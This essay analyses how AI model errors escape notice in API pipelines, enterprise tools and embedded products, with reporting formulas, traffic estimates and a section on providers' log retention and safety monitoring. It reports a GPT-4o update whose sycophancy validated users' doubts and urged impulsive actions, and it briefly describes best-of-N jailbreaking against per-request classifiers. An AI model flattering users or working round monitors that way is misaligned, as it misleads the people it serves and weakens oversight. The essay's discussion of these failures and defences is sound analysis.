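# How failures go unnoticed when AI models run behind APIs, in enterprise tools and inside other products

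## How users find AI failures, and which uses they never see

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer requests in text. Most people know these models from chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, but companies also build them into their own software. There, the answer may go to an employee, to a shopper who doesn't know a model wrote it, or straight into another program. Models make mistakes in all of these settings, and the setting strongly affects who finds the mistakes and how soon.

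A mistake that a chat user would catch can go unnoticed in automated software. For example, a model might misread the total on a supplier's invoice as €14,800 instead of €1,480. In a chat window, a user who has uploaded a photo of the invoice checks the figure against the paper copy and posts a screenshot of the error. Other people try their own invoices, some get similar errors, and an engineer at the company behind the model may see the thread. In an accounts department, software sends a scan of the same invoice to the same model, receives a number in the expected format and passes it to a payment program, which transfers €14,800. No program crashes, and although the supplier may write about the overpayment weeks later, the clerk who opens the letter will probably suspect a typing error.

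A provider is a company that develops a model and offers access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A customer is a business or developer that builds the model into its own tool or product. EU law uses the word deployer for an organisation that uses an AI system. The accounts software sends its requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which is used by programs rather than by people at a chat window. The software is part of an automated pipeline, a chain of programs in which the model's output becomes the next program's input and no person reads each item. The misread total is a silent failure, a wrong output that looks valid and raises no error message. The chat user set off crowd scrutiny, in which many independent users see outputs, recognise mistakes and can show them to others.

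### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models widely and in steps, which it calls iterative deployment, lets society find and fix their failures early. In 2022 it made an early form of this argument about its API, writing that two years of serving developers had taught it about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone". The lesson it put first was that misuse took different forms from those it had feared. A provider can learn that by watching its own traffic, without involving the public. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the argument to society as a whole. It called for a "tight feedback loop" and fewer situations with only one chance to get things right, and it named the API and open-sourcing as ways to increase use.

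Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Stanford audience that more capable models would need an even tighter feedback loop on where they work and where they don't, according to a transcript from STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme. OpenAI's fullest statement of this approach is *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Fortune (2025) covered in March. It states that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" and that the world's use of each of its models provides "valuable feedback on their risks and benefits". In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) counted iterative deployment among the most important things the company had worked out, but not as its only safety strategy.

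The most recent explicit defence of the claim that use reveals failures testing misses is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. During internal use of a model that works alone for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and restored access under closer monitoring. It concluded of its pre-release evaluations, "Deployment reveals behaviors they miss". This is decent evidence for the claim, but it comes from a small, monitored deployment inside the company, where users could speak directly to the people able to change the model, so it provides little evidence about unmonitored use.

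So the argument contains two mechanisms, a provider monitoring its own systems and the public noticing problems, which OpenAI's statements tend not to distinguish. OpenAI also counts on society having time to get used to the technology, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone spotting errors.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 post leans towards releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger, Fortune reports. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, resigned and wrote in the Atlantic in October 2026 that "the time for trial and error is over". The Indian Express reported his criticism and OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson also argued that iterative deployment inevitably produces failures, which grow as the systems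 become more capable, according to the Berliner Zeitung. OpenAI has since moved some way towards the critics' position. Its essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed that progress past successive capability thresholds should require showing that safeguards are sufficient, Mint reports.

Brundage and Robinson worry about the harm involved in learning from failures. In their reported objections, they leave open whether release reveals the failures at all, which is doubtful for an ordinary error like the misread invoice.

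### Four links between an error and a repair

For a wrong output to lead to a repair, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Reading: a person reads the output.
2. Recognition: that person sees that it is wrong.
3. Showing: the person is free to show it to others, and able to.
4. Delivery: the report reaches someone who can fix the model or the software around it.

Failures are hard to recognise because people often ask a model about things they don't know. A user who has an invoice can check what the model says about it, but one who asks for the boiling point of an obscure solvent usually can't check the answer. Some failures are also hard to recognise because they please the user. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated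 doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April, and The Decoder (2025) tied the reversal to users' complaints. Defenders of wide release can fairly cite cases like this, in which the company responded within three days.

However, the same users had helped to cause the fault. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses those signals in training and had put too much weight on short-term feedback. When users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, they encouraged more flattery. The ratings therefore recorded the failure as a success, and OpenAI corrected it only after people complained through other channels.

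Users can notice a failure and complain without the developer recognising the problem. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) acknowledges that the company had trouble distinguishing these reports from normal feedback until late August, when they became frequent and persistent enough to stand out. Its own evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic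 adds that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't look at many of the outputs that people were complaining about.

A similar thing happened the next spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Three unrelated product changes affected different groups of users at different times, so people described very different symptoms. The complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says all three faults were gone by 20 April and the API was never affected. Many of the people complaining were presumably programmers, who can tell when code doesn't run.

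Discovery took days to weeks in these cases, even though conditions were close to the best that crowd scrutiny gets. The faults were also easier to find because something had changed, and regular users could compare this week's answers with last month's. Users can't make that comparison when a model has always misread a certain layout of invoice.

### Where each kind of deployment breaks the chain

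The argument for crowd scrutiny fits consumer chat best, because the person who asks the question also reads the answer, and no contract forbids sharing a screenshot. Failures still go unreported, mainly because users often don't recognize them, for the reasons above. Inertia is the next obstacle, since most people who do spot an error just rephrase the question.

API use is different because a person may never read the model's answer. OpenAI opened its API to developers and researchers in June 2020 for building applications, and the customer decides what happens to each answer. A program may show it to a person, file it or act on it. The model can also make a tool call, a request to run a program or act on another system, so an error may result in a payment or a deleted file before anyone has read the output. The provider's computers handle every request, but its abuse monitoring uses automated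 checks to look for prohibited use, not for mistakes such as a misread total. Some customers also have zero data retention, a contract setting under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

In an enterprise deployment, an organisation's own staff or systems use the model under a business contract. Staff who read the output may well recognise errors better than users of public chat do. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a lease has the lease, and knows what a break clause looks like. But the lawyer can't post a screenshot of the error, because it would contain a client's confidential document. The natural person to tell is a manager or the IT desk, so the error may get a sensible local fix, such as a warning to colleagues, and go no further.

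An embedded product uses a model as a component, and its users often don't know which model it is or that there is one. A shopper may read a support reply and see that it is wrong, but the shopper blames the company rather than the model and complains to the company. If the company then gives a refund or corrects its own instructions to the model, the complaint is resolved without being passed on, and the model's provider doesn't learn about the failure.

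When a model runs on a phone or on an organisation's own servers, the developer has handed over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and receives no traffic. OpenAI said in a safety update that it offers its models as services partly because controlling access through an API lets it enforce its policies. Users of a self-hosted copy have no built-in way to report failures to the developer, and a correction helps only those who install the new version. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI foresees systems on personal devices and embedded hardware and suggests monitoring them remotely, but to keep humans in control of autonomous systems rather than to catch wrong answers.

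These kinds of deployment overlap. An embedded product often reaches its model through an API, and an enterprise may run its own copy of a model. A failure can therefore go unnoticed or unreported for more than one reason. For example, nobody reads the invoice system's output when it comes back through the API, and if a clerk did notice an error, confidentiality would be the next obstacle to reporting it.

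### The chain as a product

The links multiply, so a short formula captures most of this:

R = N × f × h × k × s

R is the expected number of reports that reach someone able to fix the fault. N is the number of answers, f the share of them that are wrong, h the share that a person reads, k the chance that a reader recognises an error, and s the chance that a recognised error leads to a report, which covers both showing and delivery. Providers usually count traffic in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, but N counts answers because errors and reports apply to whole answers.

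The numbers below are invented. N is 10 million, f is 1 in 10,000, k is 0.2 and s is 0.01 throughout, and only the share that people read changes.

| | Every output read (h = 1) | 2% read (h = 0.02) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that a person reads | 1,000 | 20 |
| Errors that a reader recognises | 200 | 4 |
| Expected reports (R) | 2 | 0.04 |
| Wrong outputs per report | 500 | 25,000 |

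If reports arrive independently, the chance of getting at least one is about 86% in the left column and about 4% in the right.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to iterative deployment. The number of wrong outputs per report is 1/(h × k × s), which does not depend on N. A wider release brings the first report sooner because wrong outputs accumulate faster, but on average the same number occur before that report.

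A provider also can't infer the failure rate from reports, because the same R can come from a model that rarely errs or from outputs that people rarely read. If people read every output and the model errs only once in 500,000 answers, R is again 0.04, but with 20 wrong outputs instead of 1,000.

Two reports may also be too few to matter, as Anthropic's experience in August 2025 suggests. If a provider ordinarily receives 10,000 complaints a month (again an invented figure), chance alone moves the total by about 100 either way. A fault that added 200 complaints would start to stand out. With the values above, adding that many would take 100,000 wrong outputs in the month if people read everything, and 5 million if they read 2%. The pattern is no easier for customers to see when the errors are spread among many of them. If 500 firms receive 1,000 wrong outputs between them, that is an average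 of two each, which looks like bad luck.

The value of s is partly a choice, since a contract could require a customer to pass on reports of errors. Laws require reports of serious incidents, meaning harms grave enough to trigger a legal duty, but each law defines them differently, and one overpaid invoice is unlikely to count.

The formula is crude, and it probably makes unread uses look better than they are compared with public chat. It treats each report as independent, but in public chat one report leads to others. Once a screenshot circulates, people try the same question knowing what to look for, so k for that particular error rises towards 1. An example that an engineer can reproduce is also more useful than many vague complaints. Outsiders can't test an automated pipeline in this way.

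The formula also misses some discoveries because it leaves out people who never see the output but run into its consequences, such as the supplier who was overpaid €13,320. This route is slow and relies on the person who gained from the error to mention it, and the supplier can't report a fault in a model she doesn't know exists.

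## How much model use falls outside public view

No provider publishes the share of its traffic that falls outside public view. Companies instead announce growth figures, such as API tokens per minute, weekly users and revenue. They choose these figures to impress customers and investors, but the figures can still be used to calculate limits on that share.

API traffic is a sensible starting point for estimating what share of model output the public cannot scrutinize, because it is the closest figure that companies track. But it includes some output that does reach the public, and it leaves out a lot of output that has no outside reader and involves no customer's API request.

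### Google

Google comes closest to publishing the two figures needed to calculate what share of its model use runs through APIs. In *I/O 2026*, the text of a May conference speech, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) said Google's APIs were processing roughly 19 billion tokens a minute and the company as a whole over 3.2 quadrillion a month "across our surfaces". The API rate comes to about 821 trillion tokens in a 30-day month, or about 26% of 3.2 quadrillion.

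Pichai cited the API figure to help explain the total, so the total presumably includes it. If it doesn't, the API's share is 821 trillion out of about 4 quadrillion, or 20%.

The API figure has grown a lot since. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) put it at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports that it had reached 32 billion by the October call, and describes this as a 40% jump from a few months before. (An increase from 22 to 32 billion would be 45%, so at least one of these numbers is rounded.) At 32 billion a minute, the APIs handle about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month.

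The 26% is a reasonable estimate for May, but the published numbers are consistent with an API share anywhere from 20% to 43% in October. The upper figure comes from dividing October's API traffic by May's total, and the total has almost certainly grown since then. It rose nearly sevenfold in the year to May, from about 480 trillion tokens a month, while API traffic doubled in the six months to October, a pace of fourfold a year. If the total kept its earlier pace until October, it passed 7 quadrillion tokens a month and the API share fell to about 20%.

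People read only part of the rest of Google's total, which was about 2.4 quadrillion tokens a month in May. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users, the more conversational AI Mode had over 1 billion, and the Gemini chatbot app had over 900 million. But 2.4 quadrillion tokens spread over 2.5 billion people is about 32,000 tokens, or some 24,000 words, per person per day, and nobody reads that much in search summaries. Most of these tokens must be something else, such as images, video, or the web pages that a model takes in before it writes a short answer.

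Some of the remainder may also be processing whose output no one reads. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in October that the company was speeding up the use of Gemini models "across our entire ads infrastructure", AdExchanger reports. A model that helps match an advertisement to a search produces nothing for a person to check. Google's own programmers are another source, and by May they were putting more than 3 trillion tokens a day through internal AI developer tools, according to Pichai's conference speech. That is about 3% of the company total, but if 100,000 employees shared it equally, each would account for 30 million tokens a day.

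Google does not break down the remainder. If half of it is background processing, about 63% of Google's tokens either go through the API or have no reader.

### OpenAI

OpenAI publishes a figure for API use but no total. Denise Dresser (2026), its chief revenue officer, wrote in an April note, *The next phase of enterprise AI*, that the API processes more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or more than 21.6 trillion a day. OpenAI (2026) had given the same per-minute figure a week earlier, when it announced a $122 billion funding round.

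The missing half is ChatGPT, and it takes two more quantities to fill in:

API share = A / (A + m × t)

A is the 21.6 trillion API tokens a day, m is the number of ChatGPT messages a day, and t is the average number of tokens the model processes per message. Dresser gives 900 million weekly users but no count of messages. Reports from 2025 put m at about 2.5 billion, which would be 19 messages a week for each of those users. The number has probably grown since, so the table also includes 5 billion.

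| Tokens per ChatGPT message (t) | API share if m = 2.5 billion | API share if m = 5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 90% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 59% |
| 8,640 | 50% | 33% |
| 20,000 | 30% | 18% |

If ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, it processes as many tokens as the API when messages average 8,640 tokens each. At 5 billion messages a day, that average falls to 4,320.

The result therefore depends heavily on t, which is larger than the length of a single exchange suggests. A typical question and answer might come to 300 tokens, but a chat model has no memory between messages, so the software resends the whole conversation each time. In a conversation of ten such exchanges, the model processes 300 tokens for the first message and 3,000 for the tenth, an average of 1,650. Web search, uploaded files and the hidden reasoning that some models write before answering can each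 add thousands more. An average of 1,000 to 3,000 seems plausible for everyday chat, which would put the API at between 59% and 90% of OpenAI's tokens. An average above 8,640 would require routine use of files, search or long reasoning. That is conceivable in 2026, but it would be surprising for a product with 900 million weekly users, most of whom presumably ask short questions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 3 million weekly users in April, but OpenAI did not say in either announcement whether the 15 billion includes Codex traffic. Some ChatGPT traffic also belongs with the unseen part, even though it is chat, because it comes from employees using accounts that their employers pay for.

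### What Anthropic's samples add

Anthropic has published evidence of what its customers use the API for in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Claude labels samples of anonymised transcripts by task and by style of use. The styles fall into two groups. Automation covers directive use, where Claude completes a task with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, where someone hands over a task and supplies corrections as needed. Augmentation covers learning, working through a task together with Claude, and asking Claude to check one's own work.

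In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business API use as automation, against about half of use on Claude.ai, its consumer chat service. The January edition is the most recent with a full numerical comparison. For that edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million Claude.ai conversations and one million API records from a week in November 2025. Automation made up three-quarters of the API records and 45% of the Claude.ai conversations. Directive use alone made up 64% of API records and 32% of Claude.ai conversations.

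The gap may since have narrowed. In the March edition, which used data from February, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation "decreased sharply" in API traffic. One likely reason is that Claude Code had become a large part of the sampled traffic, and a programmer working through a problem with a coding agent looks more collaborative than a script that sorts emails. If so, the scripts are still running but make up a smaller share of the traffic. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation. The same edition still described API workflows as far more likely than chat to be directive, with less need for a person in the loop.

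Collaborating on code can also involve very little human attention. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produce blog posts and articles across its products. The median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

None of this measures what share of outputs people read. The "directive" label describes how someone asked, and a person who sends a directive request, such as one to translate a paragraph into French, may well read the result. Each API record is also a single request and response with no link to earlier exchanges, so a long conversation in a chatbot built on Claude appears as separate fragments, some of which probably look like one-off instructions. And because Anthropic drew a million items from each side, the samples don't show how large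 one side is relative to the other.

The sampling also misses employees who use Claude through a company-wide subscription, such as a lawyer whose firm has one. The consumer sample covers Claude.ai's Free, Pro and Max plans, and the other sample covers API traffic.

The task labels are more useful for locating unseen work. Coding made up about half of API records in November, and broken code often fails to run, which makes the error easy to notice. Office and administrative work grew by three percentage points in three months, to 13% of records. Anthropic took this as a sign that businesses are automating back-office routines. The specific uses it listed included writing personalised sales emails to other businesses (0.47% of API records), building and maintaining invoice-processing systems (0.24%) and sorting emails into fixed categories (0.23%). These shares are small, but the total volume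 is very large. By February, the shares of sales outreach and of automated trading, which includes monitoring markets and proposing investments, had each at least doubled.

Errors may also be more common in this traffic. In the November data, Claude judged that it had completed the task in 67% of Claude.ai conversations but only 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify and correct as they go. These aren't error rates, since the model is judging itself and a record taken from the middle of a long job may look unfinished even if nothing went wrong. Still, the gap is weak evidence that f in the reporting formula, the share of answers that are wrong, is higher where h, the share that people read, is lower. If so, the rough calculations with a constant f understate the errors in automated use.

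### Why API traffic is not the same as unseen use

Some API use is visible to the public, in the simplest case because companies build public products on the API. Visitors to a website with a chatbot read its replies and can share them. The programmers who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 were also producing the kind of traffic that Anthropic includes in its API sample.

Another problem is repetition, which affects agents far more than chat. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, making tool calls as it goes, and at each step it usually processes everything that has happened so far. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the new text totals 100,000 tokens. But the model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, up to 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2.55 million. That is 25.5 times the amount of new text, compared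 with 5.5 times in the ten-message chat above.

Counting only new text could change the OpenAI estimate a good deal. If ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages average 1,650 tokens each, the API accounts for 84% of all tokens processed. If every API token came from agents like the one above, and every ChatGPT message from a chat like the one above, the API would supply about 0.85 trillion tokens of new text a day and ChatGPT 0.75 trillion, which would put the API's share at 53%. Real API use mixes agents with short single requests, so the true correction is smaller. Its size can't be calculated because the announced totals don't separate new text from repeated text.

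Token counts are also a poor measure of how many decisions models make. An agent might use 10 million tokens to fix one bug, while a program that labels incoming emails might use 500 per email. At those rates, a trillion tokens would cover 100,000 bug fixes or 2 billion emails. Both the number of chances for something to go wrong and the likelihood that anybody checks the output depend on the task.

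For finding failures, the number of answers matters more than the number of tokens, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough conversion. If the average API request uses 8,640 tokens, the API produces 2.5 billion answers a day, matching the 2025 figure for ChatGPT. At an average of 1,000 tokens, it produces 21.6 billion, nearly nine times as many. At 50,000, which is easy to reach with agents, it produces 432 million, and ChatGPT accounts for 85% of the answers. Heavy agent use therefore raises the API's share of tokens but lowers its share of answers, so where "most AI use" happens can depend on which is counted.

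### Revenue

Revenue is a second, weaker measure. Dresser put enterprise customers at more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in April and expected them to match consumers by the end of 2026. With revenue at $2 billion a month, that is at least $800 million a month from businesses.

Enterprise revenue includes both API use and ChatGPT accounts for staff, so it covers outputs that nobody reads as well as outputs that employees read under confidentiality. Both are outside public view, so the mixture is acceptable for this estimate. A bigger problem is that most consumer use brings in little revenue. In the funding announcement, OpenAI counted over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so about 94% of users paid no subscription, and advertising was then only a small pilot. These users' conversations are open to crowd scrutiny. Business use is therefore likely to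 be a smaller share of OpenAI's conversations than of its revenue, and its share of all answers could be much lower than the more than 40% of revenue it brings in.

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay per token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, an account of the filing for its stock-market listing. The rest includes consumer subscriptions such as Pro and Max. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, so more than $8 billion came from businesses paying per token. Muppidi and Hirsch report from the filing, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, that five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the nine months to 30 September. Anthropic's chance of learning about errors in that quarter of its business depends largely on how those five companies handle complaints.

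Usage among Google's customers is similarly lopsided. Pichai told investors that by July nearly 500 of its cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, and more than 2,000 enterprises had passed 100 billion.

### Use that nobody meters

All of these numbers leave out models that run on machines the developer doesn't operate. Google's Gemma models, which are small enough for local devices, had passed 900 million downloads by July, and the newest version, Gemma 4, had over 300 million in about three months. Downloads can't be converted into usage, because an automated build system may download the same model hundreds of times and never query it, while a hospital may download it once and use it on every discharge letter for a year. Since the developer receives no traffic from these copies, open-weight and on-device use is out of public view, and neither Google nor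 anyone else can measure its total size.

Even when a provider meters a company's model use, much of the output can go unread. Anthropic itself is the extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents, so they check summaries and pipelines and leave much of the output unread. Few companies use agents this heavily, but the finding undermines the assumption that someone reads the output whenever an employee asked for it.

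### A range

Pooling Google's figures for May with OpenAI's for April gives a rough estimate for two of the largest providers. Their APIs handled about 49 trillion tokens a day. Google's total was about 107 trillion, and OpenAI's was 24 trillion if ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day at 1,000 tokens each, or 65 trillion if it handled 5 billion at 8,640. The APIs therefore accounted for between 29% and 37% of the two companies' tokens. This range is narrower than OpenAI's own because Google's total is so large.

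The estimated share of model use that the public can't see ranges from 14% to 68%. The low figure uses the heavy estimate of ChatGPT use and assumes that half of all API output reaches people who are free to share it. The high figure uses the light estimate, assumes that no API output reaches such people, and adds half of Google's non-API tokens as background processing. Both one-half figures are guesses, and they account for most of the range.

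Roughly 15% to 70% of tokens fall outside public view, and a single guess would be about a third. That guess is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses paying per token, as well as workplace ChatGPT accounts and open-weight models running on private servers. Including consumer assistants from other companies would lower it, but probably by less. Even the low estimate amounts to more than 24 trillion tokens a day. The share of answers could lie outside this range, because it depends on the average size of an API request.

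A provider could narrow this considerably with data it already holds. The most valuable disclosure would be Google's split of its monthly total by product, with background processing listed separately, because the guess about that remainder accounts for 30 of the 68 points in the high estimate. OpenAI would need to publish daily ChatGPT messages and the tokens they use, with employer-paid accounts separate from personal ones. All providers could publish API request counts alongside token counts and separate new input from repeated input. Any provider that charges less for repeated input must already count the two separately.

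The last piece is harder because a provider usually can't tell from a request whether a person will read the reply. It could publish the share of tool calls with a person involved, but for ordinary text output it would have to ask its customers. A setting in each customer's account could record whether an application sends its output to the public, staff or another program, and the provider could publish the total for each group. Customers would sometimes fill it in wrongly or leave it blank, but even partial answers would replace the weakest assumption in the estimate.

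## Who can see an output: logs, retention and resellers

In the invoice example, nobody read the €14,800 figure when it came back from the model. Somebody might look for it weeks later, when the supplier writes about the overpayment, but they will find it only if a computer along the way kept a copy that a person is allowed to open.

The request starts in the accounts software, which attaches the scan to an instruction such as "return the total as a number". The software can save the prompt and the answer in a log, which would be the most useful record because the customer also has the original invoice to compare it with. But a developer has to choose to log them, and many log only technical details, such as the time, the length of the request and whether the call succeeded. A log of that kind would show the misread invoice as a successful call.

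If the firm rents its accounts software from a vendor, the request goes through the vendor's servers next. The vendor usually holds the account with the model's provider, so the vendor's settings determine what the provider stores. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page on the company's strongest models, some products built on Claude may offer zero data retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. The clerk using the software probably doesn't know which terms apply.

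The provider's automated systems check the account, count tokens for billing and run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and prohibited use. An ordinary invoice triggers no flag. The model then processes the scan and returns a number. During those few seconds, the provider's machines hold the whole exchange, regardless of the contract's storage terms. The settings that customers negotiate mostly cover what happens to the exchange afterward.

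### What the provider keeps

Providers normally keep a copy of API traffic for a limited time. OpenAI's developer documentation in 2025 gave a default of up to 30 days for the logs it uses to monitor abuse. Few people can open such logs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no employee can read retained conversations with its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the automated system has flagged the conversation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

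The misread invoice would sit unread in such a log until the system deleted it. The log could help if the customer discovered the error and asked the provider to investigate, but 30 days is short for that. Suppose the delay between an error and its discovery averages d days and follows an exponential distribution, with many short delays and a few long ones. The share of errors discovered while a 30-day log still exists is then 1 − e^(−30/d). That is 88% if d is 14 days, 49% if d is 45 days, which seems more realistic for an overpaid supplier, and 28% if d is 90 days.

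OpenAI promises eligible API customers zero data retention, which means it keeps no log of their content and its staff cannot review it (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Automated systems still check the traffic as it passes, and before this year's changes they judged each interaction separately. The law creates one exception. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image so that staff can review and report it.

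Anthropic warned customers in June that certain batch requests, prompt caching, structured outputs and its Files API, which stores uploaded documents for reuse, may override zero retention. Uploaded files stay with Anthropic until the customer deletes them. If the accounts software sent its scans through the Files API, Anthropic could still have the invoice months later, but not the wrong total that its model read from it.

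Zero retention, the option to store nothing, is mostly a setting for API traffic. Anthropic limits it to eligible APIs, products that run on a business customer's API key, and Claude Code for companies on its Enterprise plan. Claude's business chat product and Cowork use standard retention. So zero retention is available mainly for the traffic that people are least likely to read. In business chat, an employee usually reads the answer, and there is generally also a saved conversation to go back to.

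Model developers may store business customers' data, but by default they don't train on it. OpenAI uses enterprise data for training only if the customer opts in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Opting in would probably do little to reduce errors like the misread total, because the transcript contains a plausible number and no sign that it is wrong. A developer training on it would need the correct figure from somewhere else.

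### Why customers want nothing kept

Companies that ask for zero retention usually have obligations to other people. A hospital's prompts contain patients' records, a law firm's contain clients' secrets, and a manufacturer's may contain designs that lose their value if a competitor sees them. Banks hold information that could move share prices.

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo, spent months working with Anthropic to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. Help Net Security reports that many regulated firms accepted the case for monitoring but still couldn't use models that required their data to be stored. Adding Anthropic to the companies that hold their data meant notifying customers, reworking contracts and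 satisfying internal rules. Some firms also had to follow rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports.

Stored logs can also reach people nobody expected to see them. In the copyright suit between the New York Times and OpenAI, the court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The users who wrote those chats had no part in the dispute. A company that doesn't keep logs avoids the risk of having to hand them over, as well as the risk of leaking or losing them.

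This is a strong argument, but accepting it leaves fewer failures undiscovered than it might appear to. The firms objected only to outsiders reading their data, so a bank can still check its own outputs. Its staff are already cleared for the material and, unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, may know a supplier well enough to notice that €14,800 is an odd amount.

Zero retention prevents a provider from comparing outputs across customers. This matters when a fault is spread thinly over many customers, because only the provider's systems have handled all the wrong outputs. It also prevents the provider from reviewing past outputs. When Anthropic found the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude in August 2025, stored outputs could in principle have helped it estimate how many were bad and which customers had received them. Without stored outputs, a provider has at best technical records, such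 as which server handled which request, and a customer that kept no log can't check either.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that encryption and related techniques can improve both the prevention of misuse and investigation of failures, and the assurances customers get about their data. People often treat these obligations as conflicting. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 test Tetali's argument, at least for misuse.

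### Retention for the strongest models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it made 30-day storage of prompts and outputs compulsory for its strongest models on every platform, including for business customers who previously had zero retention. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each request may look unremarkable to a classifier that checks it alone. Similarly, a thief using a company's stolen credentials can send requests that look like the company's own.

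Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's prediction that its 30-day retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The policy was unpopular but has survived, and by November it covered versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Older Claude models keep their previous settings. Anthropic has argued that detection requires storing data for a meaningful time, but Help Net Security points out that Anthropic never claimed the period had to be 30 days.

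Anthropic changed the location of the stored data instead. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, announced a system in which the 30 days of prompts and responses sit in cloud storage that the customer controls, under the customer's encryption keys. The company opened a public beta on 23 November. It works in four steps:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's responses go into the customer's own storage, and Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
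2. Anthropic's software scans the stored data for patterns across requests. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that these are occasional 15-minute scans.
3. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that it contains no prompts or responses, so an analyst who wants to see what happened must open the customer's logs.
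4. The customer decides how to respond. Anthropic also receives an alert, according to Turow, but can't open the data behind it.

In the meantime, eligible customers can have ordinary zero retention with the Fable models, but only for their own internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement.

As a side effect, the new system keeps every prompt and answer from the past 30 days in the company's own storage, even if the company never wrote logs. This matters more for ordinary errors than the scans do, because the company could check the stored answers. Suppose it compares a random 200 invoices a week with the model's readings. If the errors are scattered, at 1 in 10,000, the check will find about one every 50 weeks, which is hardly worth the effort. But if the model always misreads one supplier's layout, and that layout makes up 1% of invoices, a single week's sample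 has an 87% chance of including at least one misread invoice. Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated errors like this, which crowd scrutiny can't reach in a pipeline.

The system doesn't require anyone to do this, and the alerts go to security teams, who look for intruders and runaway agents rather than wrong totals.

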